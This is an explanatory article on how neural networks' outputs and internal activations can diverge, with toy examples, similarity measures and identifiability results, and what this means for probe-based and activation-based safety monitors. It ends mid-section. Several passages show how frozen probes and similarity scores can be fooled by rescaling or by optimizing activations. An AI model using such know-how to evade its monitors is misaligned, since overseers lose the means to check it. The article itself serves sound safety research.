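# When neural networks' behavior and internal representations diverge, and what that means for safety checks

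## What does it mean for two models to behave alike, or to be alike inside?

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Developers set the weights by training the program on examples instead of writing rules by hand. Researchers can compare two networks by giving them the same inputs and comparing either their outputs or the numbers each network computes on the way to its output. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of some fifty measures, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) call similarity between the outputs functional similarity and similarity between the intermediate numbers representational similarity.

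Behaving alike and being alike inside often do not go together. Two networks can give the same answers while computing quite different internal numbers, and they can also disagree when their internal numbers are the same. This matters because AI developers now use internal numbers to help judge whether a model is safe.

### Inside a language model

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, combines them according to its weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its activations. A layer's representation of a set of inputs is the table of its activations, with one row for each input.

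A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one as the next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which carry a running vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token from the first layer to the last. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. *VIAS* (2026) notes that the model's next token depends on this stream, so editing the stream changes what the model does.

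Elhage and colleagues also pointed out that rotating the residual stream, along with all the weights that read from or write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A single entry of the stream therefore has no fixed meaning, and comparing two models entry by entry can make them look different even when they differ only by a rotation.

A chatbot works by predicting the next token. Its chat template turns a conversation into one long sequence, with fixed tokens that mark who wrote what. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used library for running open models, says that a model performs far worse with the wrong markers. For many models, the template ends the prompt with tokens that open the assistant's turn. Without them, the model may continue the user's message. These opening tokens are also a good place to measure activations. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports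 that activations there carry strong signals of whether the text is harmful, and that a simple linear rule can detect these signals in models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families, among others.

Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, which gives a base model, and then fine-tune it: they train it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to hold a conversation or to refuse dangerous requests. In full fine-tuning every weight can change. A cheaper method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each original weight matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the network adds to it:

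W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W has m rows and n columns, full fine-tuning adjusts mn numbers, while LoRA adjusts only r(m + n), where the rank r is the width of the thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, but worse when the dataset exceeds the capacity of the added matrices.

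Much of the evidence about internals comes from linear probes and from steering. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. Researchers collect activations on labeled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and fit a weight for each activation. The probe then computes the weighted sum and compares it with a threshold. None of this changes the model. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probing began as a way to find out what information can be read linearly from a frozen model, and researchers later adapted it for safety monitoring. Even in monitoring, a successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

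Steering tests more directly whether a model uses the information it represents. Researchers add a vector to the residual stream while the model runs, leaving the weights fixed, and observe how the output changes. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a common method, in which the steering vector is the difference between the average activations for two contrasting groups of examples.

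### Measuring whether two models behave alike

The crudest measure of functional similarity is the difference in accuracy, which can be zero even when two models get different questions right. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, studied language models before and after quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. In their example, a model scores 75% both before and after, but 15% of the questions go from right to wrong and another 15% go from wrong to right. Out of 100 questions, both versions are right on 60, both are wrong on 10, and only one is right on the other 30. If two models each have accuracy α, the share of questions that both get right can range from 2α − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to α. At 60% accuracy, it can be as low as 20%.

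One way to measure how alike two models behave is the agreement rate, the share of inputs on which they give the same answer. But very accurate models must agree on most inputs, however unlike they are in other respects. Two classifiers that are each right 99% of the time can differ on at most 2% of inputs.

A language model also gives a probability for every possible next token, so two models can favor the same token with very different confidence. The usual measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one model's probabilities p and another's q, it is the sum over all tokens of p log(p/q), which is zero when the distributions match and grows as they move further apart. It does not measure whether the favored token changed. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and one model splits them 51–49 while the other splits them 49–51. The favorite changes, but the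 KL divergence is only about 0.0008. If the split goes from 99–1 to 80–20 instead, the favorite stays the same and the divergence is about 0.18, more than two hundred times as large.

Averaging over many tokens reduces this problem but does not remove it. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 open models with their originals and measured how often the top token changed. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, was close to that frequency, with a median ratio of changed tokens to total variation of 1.05. Estimating the frequency from KL divergence required taking its square root and multiplying by a factor that varied fourfold across models and texts. In comparisons of compressed models across different originals and texts, KL divergence was lower for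 the model with more changed top tokens in 11% of cases, compared with 1% for total variation.

All of these numbers describe two models on a particular set of inputs. Klabunde and colleagues caution that high agreement may only mean that the inputs were easy, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to bring out differences. For example, in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found LoRA models that were almost equally accurate on the task they were trained for but behaved very differently elsewhere, depending on settings such as the learning rate. Some had lost much more of the base model's abilities than others.

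Safety behavior has the same problem. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) report in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that all their models tended to refuse the plainest harmful requests, so a test made up of those would show little difference between them. But on jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past a refusal, models with the same data and the same safety training differed noticeably if their first stage of training had started from different random seeds.

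Two models' agreement on a test set doesn't, by itself, show how often they will agree on other inputs. It may be reasonable to assume that the test inputs are a fair sample of what ordinary users will send, in which case the models should agree on those users' inputs at the same rate, within sampling error. But we can't assume that the test inputs are a fair sample of an attacker's prompts.

### Measuring whether two models are alike inside

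To measure representational similarity, researchers feed both models the same inputs, record the activations at a chosen layer of each, and compute how closely the two sets agree, ignoring differences they consider irrelevant. The standard example is the order of the neurons, which is arbitrary, so most measures give the same score whatever the order. A measure that ignores a change by design is said to be invariant to it, and the many measures in use differ mainly in their invariances. The order of outputs does matter, because each position has a fixed meaning. Klabunde and colleagues note that a measure which ignored it would treat two classifiers as equivalent even if each were completely certain of a different class.

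Combining the two kinds of similarity gives four cases.

| | Same internals | Different internals |
|---|---|---|
| **Same outputs** | A model and an exact copy of it | Two small networks that learn the same boundary almost perfectly with different hidden neurons |
| **Different outputs** | Two networks that share every layer except the last | A network before any training and the same network afterward |

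The example at the top right comes from *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026), in which two small networks learned the outline of an ellipse. Both were about 99% accurate, but the lines corresponding to their hidden neurons clearly differed when the networks were compared neuron by neuron. Some of that mismatch may only mean that similar neurons were in a different order in each network.

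The case at the bottom left is perhaps the least intuitive, and a network small enough to work out by hand shows how it happens. It has two possible inputs, a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1). Its hidden layer simply copies the input, so the activations are (1, 1) for a and (1, −1) for b. The readout, the part that turns the representation into an output, multiplies the two activations by the weights [1, 1] and adds up the results:

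- for a, 1×1 + 1×1 = 2
- for b, 1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0

Now keep the hidden layer and change the readout weights to [1, −1]:

- for a, 1×1 + (−1)×1 = 0
- for b, 1×1 + (−1)×(−1) = 2

The outputs have swapped, but the hidden activations are identical, so any sensible similarity measure will give those activations a perfect score. If an output of 2 stands for refusing a request and 0 for complying with it, the second network refuses exactly the requests that the first one complies with.

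A probe on the hidden layer would not detect the difference either. Suppose someone fits a probe to the first network and finds that the second activation is positive whenever the network refuses. That rule is always right for the first network but always wrong for the second, even though the activations it reads are the same in both.

The same toy example also shows how a test can miss a difference in behavior. With readout weights of [2, 0], the output is 2 for both inputs. A tester who tried only a would see 2 from both this network and the original, and would have no reason to suspect that they give different outputs for b.

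Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out a general result for two-layer linear networks, which only multiply and add. Two such networks can compute the same function with different hidden representations, or different functions with the same hidden representation. The paper's simulations suggest that the same is true of nonlinear networks.

The conclusion depends on how the terms are defined. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines functional similarity by what a readout could extract from a representation for a given task. Under that definition, similar representations do guarantee similar function. The toy networks count as alike in this sense because either readout would work with either hidden layer. But each model's output comes from the readout it actually has, so networks that are alike in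 this sense can still respond differently to the same request.

If two models behave differently on some input, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference, as Klabunde and colleagues observe. This limits how misleading the toy example can be. But researchers often read only one layer, which makes every later layer part of the readout. If two 60-layer models have matching activations at layer 20, the 40 layers after it may still differ. Finding out how often this happens requires studying trained models, because the toy example is only arithmetic with four numbers.

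### Why safety checks read activations

There are too many possible inputs to find out whether a model is dangerous by trying them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible prompts of just 20 tokens, and real prompts can be thousands of tokens long. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that creators and users routinely discover capabilities, some of them problematic, even years after a large model is trained. A model may also behave well on every input that resembles a test but badly on some rare trigger.

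Developers therefore also look at activations, hoping to detect trouble before it appears in the output, or on inputs where it never does. A *representation-based safety check* is a test that judges a model, or one of its responses, from activations instead of from outputs alone. It can work only if activations and behavior are linked, and if the link holds beyond the examples used to establish it. In the toy network, changing one sign in the readout was enough to break that link.

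Some of these checks judge a single response. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that scores every token as the model generates it, so the system can intervene partway through a harmful answer. The usual alternative is a second language model that reads the first model's input and output. The probe takes less compute because it reuses numbers the first model has already computed. Accuracy is harder to achieve, particularly in cybersecurity, where legitimate defense and forbidden attacks can look much alike.

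Other checks judge a whole model. Before a release, a developer might compare the new version's activations with those of an earlier version it trusts, or search them for signs of a behavior that training introduced and testing missed. These checks depend much more heavily on the link between activations and behavior. A monitor only has to judge one response at a time, and its developers can measure its error rate on thousands of labeled responses. A verdict on a whole model has to cover inputs that nobody has run, and there are few models with known hidden faults to use for measuring how often such verdicts are wrong.

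## How can one behavior come from many different representations?

The toy network with inputs a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1) has a hidden layer that copies its input and a readout with weights [1, 1], so it outputs 2 for a and 0 for b. Now multiply the first hidden unit by 10 and the second by 0.1. The activations become (10, 0.1) for a and (10, −0.1) for b. To compensate, divide the readout weights by the same factors, which gives [0.1, 10]:

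- for a, 0.1×10 + 10×0.1 = 2
- for b, 0.1×10 + 10×(−0.1) = 0

The outputs are the same as before, as they would be for any other input. But the two hidden vectors, which used to be at right angles, now point in almost the same direction. Their cosine similarity has risen from 0 to 0.9998, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Someone who used the hidden layer to judge whether the network treats a and b alike would reach opposite conclusions about two networks that always give the same outputs.

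A frozen probe, fitted on the first network and applied unchanged to the second, can also fail. Suppose the probe adds the two activations and flags an input if the sum is above 1. In the original network the sums are 2 for a and 0 for b, so it flags only a. In the rescaled network they are 10.1 and 9.9, so it flags both. A new probe fitted to the rescaled network would separate the two inputs perfectly, because the information is still in the activations.

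The factors 10 and 0.1 are one choice among many. Let W₁ be the matrix of weights into the hidden layer, W₂ the readout matrix, and Q any invertible matrix, meaning one whose effect another matrix, Q⁻¹, can undo. If we replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, the network computes W₂Q⁻¹QW₁, which equals the original W₂W₁. For a hidden layer of 1,000 units, Q contains a million numbers, and nearly any choice of them works.

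Applying Q to two hidden vectors h and k changes their dot product, a basic measure of similarity, from hᵀk to hᵀQᵀQk. If Q is a rotation, QᵀQ is the identity matrix, so all lengths and angles stay the same even though the individual activations change. If Q stretches some directions more than others, as in the toy network, the lengths and angles change too. Scores such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compare two networks through their tables of pairwise similarities, are therefore unaffected by rotation but generally change under uneven stretching.

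### Which solutions fix the similarities

Braun and colleagues worked out how much of this freedom is left when a network has to fit its training data as well as possible. They studied two-layer linear networks trained to minimize the mean squared error, with a hidden layer wide enough not to be a bottleneck. The best-fitting weights are then exactly those that satisfy

W₂W₁Σxx = Σyx

where Σxx is the covariance matrix of the inputs and Σyx is the covariance between targets and inputs. Only the product W₂W₁ appears in the condition. The set of all weights that satisfy it is called the solution manifold, and a network can wander along it indefinitely, with its hidden activations changing while its outputs on the training data stay put. In a simulation of such a random walk, a linear decoder fitted to the hidden layer at the start soon stopped working.

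Q accounts for only part of the freedom. Some directions in the input space never occur in the training data, so the weights on them can take any value. If the corner pixels of every training image are black, for example, training doesn't constrain the weights on those pixels. The hidden layer can also represent or omit directions that do occur but are irrelevant to the task, as long as the readout cancels their contribution.

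Braun and colleagues distinguish four types of solution on the manifold by what the weights minimize, if anything, besides the training error. In the table, "size" means the sum of the squared entries.

| Solution type | What it also minimizes | Are the pairwise similarities fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares | Size of the overall map W₂W₁ | No |
| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the hidden activations on the training data, plus size of the readout weights | Yes |
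| Minimum weight-norm | Size of the weights in both layers | Yes |

A least-squares solution determines the network's output for every input, including inputs unlike any in the training data, but leaves unspecified how the computation is split between the two layers. The two minimum-norm types penalize each layer separately, so stretching one layer and shrinking the other changes the total penalty.

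The toy network's squared weights add up to 4 in the original version and about 200 in the rescaled one. The smallest possible total is 2√2, or about 2.83. A network with that total represents only the sum of the two inputs, because the output doesn't depend on their difference. It maps b to the zero vector and a to a vector of length 1.68 that can point in any direction. Minimizing the weights therefore fixes the lengths of the representations and the angles between them, but leaves individual activations arbitrary.

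Braun and colleagues call a representation task-specific if the training data fully determine its table of similarities, and task-agnostic if the table also depends on which weights the network has. In one example, a network learns where 16 items, such as a pea, belong in a tree of categories. The inputs are random vectors, so any resemblance between them is accidental. The hidden similarities reproduce the tree in the minimum representation-norm solution, but mix it with the accidental resemblances in the minimum weight-norm solution. For the two task-agnostic types of solution, the researchers found weights that solve the task while the hidden activations look like an elephant when plotted as an image.

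Networks are often compared by how well a linear regression predicts one network's activations from another's, but a good fit does not necessarily mean that they compute the same function. Over random walks on the manifold, the fit depended more on the type of solution than on whether the two networks computed the same function. Task-agnostic representations predicted others well, even those of networks with a different function, because they also contained information that the task did not need.

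### Noise in the inputs and noise in the weights

A network that could use many representations might end up with a task-specific one because that representation generalizes better or is more robust to noise. Braun and colleagues tested these explanations mathematically and ruled out all but one.

Better performance on new data can't be the reason, at least in these networks, because the error on any dataset depends only on the product W₂W₁, not on how it is split between the layers. The original and rescaled toy networks will therefore get the same score on any test.

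Requiring robustness to noisy inputs doesn't determine the hidden representation either, because two networks with the same overall map, W₂W₁, make the same output error when an input is slightly off. The expected error from input noise grows with the size of W₂W₁, so minimizing this error favors least-squares solutions, which still allow almost any hidden representation.

Noise in the weights is different, because it affects each layer separately. Suppose noise raises the first readout weight in the toy network by 0.1. In the original network, the output for a goes from 2 to 2.1. In the rescaled network, the weight goes from 0.1 to 0.2, and because it multiplies an activation of 10, the output goes from 2 to 3. With the noise in the two layers suitably scaled, the expected error grows with the size of the hidden activations plus the size of the readout weights. The minimum representation-norm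 solution minimizes this sum, so robustness to weight noise does force a task-specific representation.

Someone inspecting a model can learn little about how its hidden layer is organized from good test scores and stable answers on noisy inputs, but can learn more from how sensitive the model is to small changes in its weights.

### What nonlinear layers rule out

Practical networks apply a nonlinear function between layers, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With a ReLU, most choices of Q change the network's output, because a rotation applied before the ReLU generally can't be undone after it. Two changes still always preserve the output: reordering the neurons, and multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number while dividing its outgoing weights by the same number.

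Reordering and rescaling neurons may be the only ways to change a ReLU network's weights while keeping its function exactly the same. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved that this is true throughout some region of weight settings whenever the input layer and every hidden layer have at least two neurons. But they also constructed a region where other changes preserve the function, even though no neuron can be removed.

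*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a lower bound on the share of weight settings that are well-behaved in networks with two hidden layers. The bound is about 99% with ten neurons in each hidden layer, and it approaches 100% as the first hidden layer gets wider. The result can't be extended to deeper networks by checking a few layers at a time. The paper describes a stack of three layers in which the function computed by the first two determines their weights, and the same is true of the last two, but not of all three together. The second layer's outputs stay within a limited range, and over that range the third layer's ReLUs never have a negative number to set to zero. The third layer then behaves like a linear one, so different weights can again produce the same function.

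All this applies to networks that agree on every possible input. Agreement on a finite set of images is a much weaker requirement, and Braun and colleagues showed how much freedom it leaves in the internal representations. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and recorded the hidden activations for 1,024 training images. This gave a square table of about a million numbers. They then used an optimization program to adjust the network until the table, viewed as a picture, looked like two elephants, while keeping the predicted digit the same for every image in the training set.

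The elephants don't contradict the uniqueness theorems, because the network's function could change. Only its top choice for each training image had to stay the same, so its confidence and its answers to other images could shift. A safety test that records only whether a model refused each of a few thousand prompts constrains the model in a similar way.

Braun and colleagues also tried changes that preserve the network's outputs exactly. They rescaled neurons, duplicated neurons while halving the outgoing weights, and added neurons with outgoing weights of zero. They also altered the weights on input directions that never occur in the data, which preserves the outputs on the data but not on all other inputs. With exact changes alone, they could replace a table of similarities that reflected the ten digits with one that did not.

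Without noise, the altered networks had the same test error as the originals. Input noise hurt only the networks with altered weights on unused input directions. Weight noise hurt the other three kinds to varying degrees, though duplication reduced the effect because the noise in the two copies partly averaged out. These results broadly match the linear theory, but they come from small networks on an easy task.

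### When two models give the same probabilities

The internal representations of two language models can differ far less if the models assign the same probability to every token on all inputs than if they match only on their top choices.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied a family of models that includes language models of the GPT type. Such a model turns an input x into a final-layer vector f(x), the embedding, and has a fixed vector g(y), the unembedding, for each token y. The dot product of the two is the token's score, or logit. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates the scores and divides by their total:

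p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. A result from earlier work, which Nielsen and colleagues restate and prove, is known as linear identifiability. If two models have embeddings of the same dimension M and assign the same probabilities on every input, then one invertible matrix A turns the second model's embeddings into the first's, so that f(x) = Af′(x) for all x.

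The proof is short. Pick a reference token y₀ and compare the probability of some other token yᵢ with it. The total cancels, which leaves

log p(yᵢ|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(yᵢ) − g(y₀))

The left side is the same for both models, so the right side must be too. If we choose M tokens yᵢ whose difference vectors g(yᵢ) − g(y₀) are linearly independent (none is a linear combination of the others), we get M equations, enough to solve for the M entries of f(x) in terms of f′(x). The solution is f′(x) multiplied by a matrix that depends only on the unembeddings, so the matrix is the same for every input.

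The proof requires a diversity condition, meaning that enough tokens must have independent difference vectors and the input embeddings must also spread over all M dimensions. The requirement on the input embeddings ensures that A is invertible. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer embedding dimensions, so Nielsen and colleagues consider the diversity condition easy to satisfy there. The layers below the embedding can differ to any degree.

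Even this strong result leaves the same freedom as in the toy network. The matrix A can stretch one direction by 10 and shrink another by the same factor, so the angles between embeddings can differ even when the probabilities are identical. A linear probe can still find the same properties in both representations. If a probe with weights w reads some property from f, a probe with weights Aᵀw gives exactly the same readings from f′. But the new weights have to be calculated or fitted, and the original probe may fail on f′ if it is reused unchanged.

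### Why a small divergence is not enough

Two separately trained models never produce exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues proved that even when the KL divergence between two models' probabilities is small, their embeddings need not be even approximately related by a linear map.

Their construction starts from a model whose embeddings form one cluster per label, with each cluster closest in direction to its own label's unembedding. A second model has the same clusters in a different order. For example, with four labels in a plane, the first model might place its clusters around a circle in the order cat, dog, truck, ship, and the second in the order cat, truck, dog, ship. Cat is then opposite truck in the first model but opposite dog in the second. A linear map always sends opposite points to opposite points, so no linear map can turn one arrangement into the other.

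Lengthening all the unembeddings by the same factor, while keeping the embeddings fixed, raises the probability that both models assign to the correct label. If the embeddings have length 1 and lie exactly along their labels' directions, unembeddings of length 3 give the correct label a probability of 91%, and the KL divergence between the models is 0.13. At length 10, the probability is 99.99% and the divergence is about 0.0005. Longer unembeddings can bring the divergence arbitrarily close to zero, while the embeddings remain just as incompatible.

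This happens because KL divergence weights each label by its probability. Given a picture of a cat, the two models rank dog and truck differently because their clusters are arranged differently. But both labels are so improbable that this difference adds almost nothing to the divergence. In a simulation of the construction by Nielsen and colleagues, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the unembeddings grew. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map connects two sets of vectors, never rose above 0.001.

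Two classifiers can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have embeddings that are not related by any linear map. Nielsen and colleagues point out that language models, too, often assign a substantial probability to only a few next tokens and a low probability to the many others.

They looked for the same effect in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. The embeddings had only two dimensions, so the arrangement was easy to plot. In one training run the truck cluster lay between automobile and ship, and in another between automobile and horse. The two models had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. This is good evidence that equally successful models can organize their embeddings differently. It is weaker evidence for the theorem's more surprising claim, because the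 KL divergence between these models was about 1.1, which is not small. Representing ten classes in only two dimensions may also exaggerate the problem.

### Distances that do constrain the embeddings

KL divergence fails because it neglects improbable labels, so Nielsen and colleagues propose a distance in which an improbable label can matter as much as a probable one. Their log-likelihood variance distance takes the logarithms of the two models' probabilities and divides them by how much those logarithms normally vary. It then measures how unevenly the models differ across inputs and across labels.

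They proved that if this distance is at most ε, a certain measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of embedding dimensions. The measure never exceeds 1 in the cases of interest, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M). For an embedding with 4,096 dimensions, that threshold is about 0.00012. For the CIFAR-10 models, which had M equal to 2, the threshold is 0.25, and their distance was far above it at about 1.55.

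A follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses a simpler distance: the square root of the average squared difference between the two models' logits, after centering them. If it is small enough, the embeddings must be close to linearly related. The paper also shows that KL divergence can limit the logit distance after all, provided that no label's probability ever falls below some floor τ:

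(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.001 would then guarantee only that the squared logit distance is below about 23,000, which is too loose a bound to be useful in practice.

The gap matters in distillation, where developers train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The 2026 paper's clearest experiment used generated images of birds. The teacher had learned to recognize 33 kinds of bird, and a linear classifier could also read attributes such as crest color from its embeddings. Each student learned by minimizing either KL divergence from the teacher or a logit distance.

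| | Accuracy on bird class | Accuracy of a linear classifier on attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Students trained on logit distance | 0.92 | 0.72 to 0.75 |

Guessing would score about 0.03 on the attributes. So a student can slightly outperform its teacher at the teacher's task while losing nearly everything a linear classifier could read from the teacher's embeddings. If a safety team had wanted to monitor one of these attributes, testing how well the student names birds would not have revealed the loss.

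The students trained on logit distance also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so the other student had not matched the teacher's probabilities as closely as it could have. Its poor attribute score may partly reflect incomplete training. The paper's experiments covered only image datasets and a small synthetic set of two-dimensional points, and Nielsen and colleagues leave distilling large language models to future work.

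### How far the theory reaches

These theorems prove that certain networks exist, but not how often training produces them. Braun and colleagues make no assumption about the learning algorithm, but they note that gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to reach certain solutions even when nothing in the training objective favors them. This tendency is called implicit regularization.

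When gradient descent trains a two-layer linear network in very small steps, the quantity W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ stays constant. If all the weights start near zero, this quantity starts and stays near zero, so the two layers have to grow in balance. Training from tiny weights therefore can't produce the rescaled toy network, where one entry of the quantity is 99.99, but it can reach the minimum weight-norm solution, where the quantity is zero. Braun and colleagues likewise found task-specific representations in MNIST networks they trained from small weights. Many developers add an explicit penalty on large weights, which also pushes training toward the minimum weight-norm solution.

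This is a good reason to expect ordinary training to produce more similar representations than the theorems require. It also explains why elephants don't appear by accident, and why the researchers had to optimize the activations directly to produce them. But the argument offers no protection against someone who optimizes activations this way. We also can't tell from it which preferences carry over to large transformers, whose training involves large steps and many nonlinear layers.

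There is some evidence that wider networks learn more similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks to classify points in a plane, with 20 random seeds at each of five widths from 16 to 256 neurons, and kept those that were more than 90% accurate. As width increased, the networks' output distributions moved closer together, as measured by the log-likelihood variance distance, and their embeddings became more alike. This happened even where the distance was too large for the theorem to guarantee anything. However, the problems and embeddings were two-dimensional, and even the widest network was tiny compared with language models. The 2026 follow-up acknowledges that other researchers have observed more linear similarity than its bounds can explain, and suggests that what happens early in training may be part of the cause.

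Linear identifiability is also limited to the final embeddings, whereas safety probes often read earlier layers. The proof depends on the embeddings' linear relation to the logits, but activations from middle layers pass through later attention and nonlinear functions before they affect the output.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extended the theory to middle layers by also assuming that the later layers roughly preserve distances. If those layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, then two models with the same outputs have middle-layer representations that match up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, with an error of at most √(2L + L²) times a constant. The bound loosens quickly as L grows. A 1% distortion gives a multiplier of 0.14, while a tenfold distortion, like the one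 in the rescaled toy network, gives nearly 10. A layer that discards information can't satisfy the assumption, because it sends separate points to the same place. Nelson and colleagues say the condition is difficult to test in practice.

They also measured how well separately trained models line up. For two copies of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, matching individual dimensions left an average error of 22% of the representation's diameter. The best rotation reduced it to 15%, and the best linear map to 13%. For a pair of ResNet-18 image classifiers, the corresponding errors were 38%, 21% and 17.5%. The models share a good deal of structure, much more than the elephant network would suggest. Yet the linear map removed less than half of the error for the language models, even though it was fitted to that particular pair.

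## What do similarity scores measure, and what do they miss?

The two copies of Pythia-160M looked more alike when compared under the best linear map than when compared dimension by dimension, although the two comparisons differed only in the adjustment they allowed. Every similarity score depends on such a choice, so a score of 0.95 means little until we know which differences don't affect it.

### Five common scores

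Suppose two networks process the same n inputs, and we record one layer of each. Let X be the first network's table of activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let Y be the second network's table. We first subtract each column's average from its entries. For any table M, ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The formulas below follow the survey by Klabunde and colleagues.

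Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. For each network, it lists how far apart the activations are for every pair of inputs. The score is the correlation between the two lists of distances:

RSA = corr(distances in X, distances in Y)

With 1,000 inputs, each list has 499,500 entries. Researchers often compare the lists using a rank correlation, so a high score means that pairs of inputs far apart in one network tend to be far apart in the other.

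Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the first network's activations and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones:

ρᵢ = max corr(Xuᵢ, Yvᵢ)

Here uᵢ and vᵢ are the weights. The simplest overall score is the average of the ρᵢ.

Procrustes distance measures what remains after the best rotation or reflection Q, usually after scaling both tables so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1:

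d = min ‖XQ − Y‖

A distance of 0 means the two tables have exactly the same shape. Some researchers report 1 − d, so higher numbers mean greater similarity.

Linear centered kernel alignment (linear CKA) uses the covariances between neurons:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every neuron in one network and every neuron in the other. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. We get the same number by making a table for each network of the dot products between all pairs of inputs, then taking the cosine similarity of the two tables.

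Linear predictivity is the fit of a linear regression from one network's activations to the other's:

R² = 1 − min ‖Y − XW‖² / ‖Y‖²

The minimum is over all weight matrices W. The score depends on which network is used to predict the other, because a network that represents many properties may predict one that represents few, but not the other way round.

### Which differences should count?

None of the five scores changes if we reorder the neurons or multiply all of a network's activations by the same positive number. Rotation makes no difference either, provided that RSA uses ordinary straight-line distances. (The original version of RSA used correlations between activation patterns, which a rotation can change.)

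Stretching either network's representation more in some directions than in others doesn't change the CCA score. It can change linear predictivity, but only when applied to the network being predicted. The other three scores treat such stretching as a difference between the networks.

Klabunde and colleagues recount a dispute over whether a similarity score should ignore stretching. One side argues that it should, because the next layer can undo the stretching. The other side replies that stretching affects training, and that CCA, which ignores it, gives a perfect score to any two representations of full rank, however unrelated, if the layer has more neurons than there are test inputs. CCA would therefore be useless for comparing layers of 4,096 neurons on 1,000 prompts.

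The original and rescaled toy networks always give the same outputs. On the inputs a and b and their negatives, their CCA score is 1, but their linear CKA score is only 0.71. The lower CKA score reflects a difference that has no effect on behavior.

### A near-perfect score for unrelated refusals

CKA can also miss important differences between models. For example, the hidden layers of two chatbots might each represent two uncorrelated features. One feature, perhaps the topic of the request, has a variance of 100 and is identical in both models. The other has a variance of 1 and determines whether the model refuses. The two models' refusal features are independent of each other, so if each model refuses half of all requests, they make the same decision only half the time.

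The covariances within each model are 100 and 1. Between the models, they are 100 for the shared feature and 0 for the small ones. CKA squares and adds them:

CKA = (100² + 0²) / (√(100² + 1²) × √(100² + 1²)) = 10,000 / 10,001 ≈ 0.9999

The score would be 1 if the models agreed on every refusal, and 0.0001 lower if they agreed on refusals no more often than expected by chance.

The table compares this pair with the rescaled toy networks. For the refusal pair, each feature takes two equally common values, and the inputs cover every combination.

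| Score | Rescaled pair (identical outputs) | Refusal pair (unrelated refusals) |
|---|---|---|
| RSA (rank correlation of distances) | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| CCA (average correlation) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Procrustes (1 − d) | 0.24 | 0.86 |
| Linear CKA | 0.71 | 0.9999 |
| Linear predictivity (R²) | 1 | 0.99 |

CKA and Procrustes both give higher similarity scores to the models with unrelated refusals than to the networks with identical outputs. CCA does best here because it weights every direction equally, but this also means that directions containing only noise can dominate its score.

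Of the five scores, CKA gives the most weight to high-variance features because it squares the covariances. Suppose each chatbot had 100 small, unshared features instead of one. Half of each model's total variance would be unrelated to the other model, yet CKA would still be 0.99, while the Procrustes similarity would be 0.

### Why some features dominate

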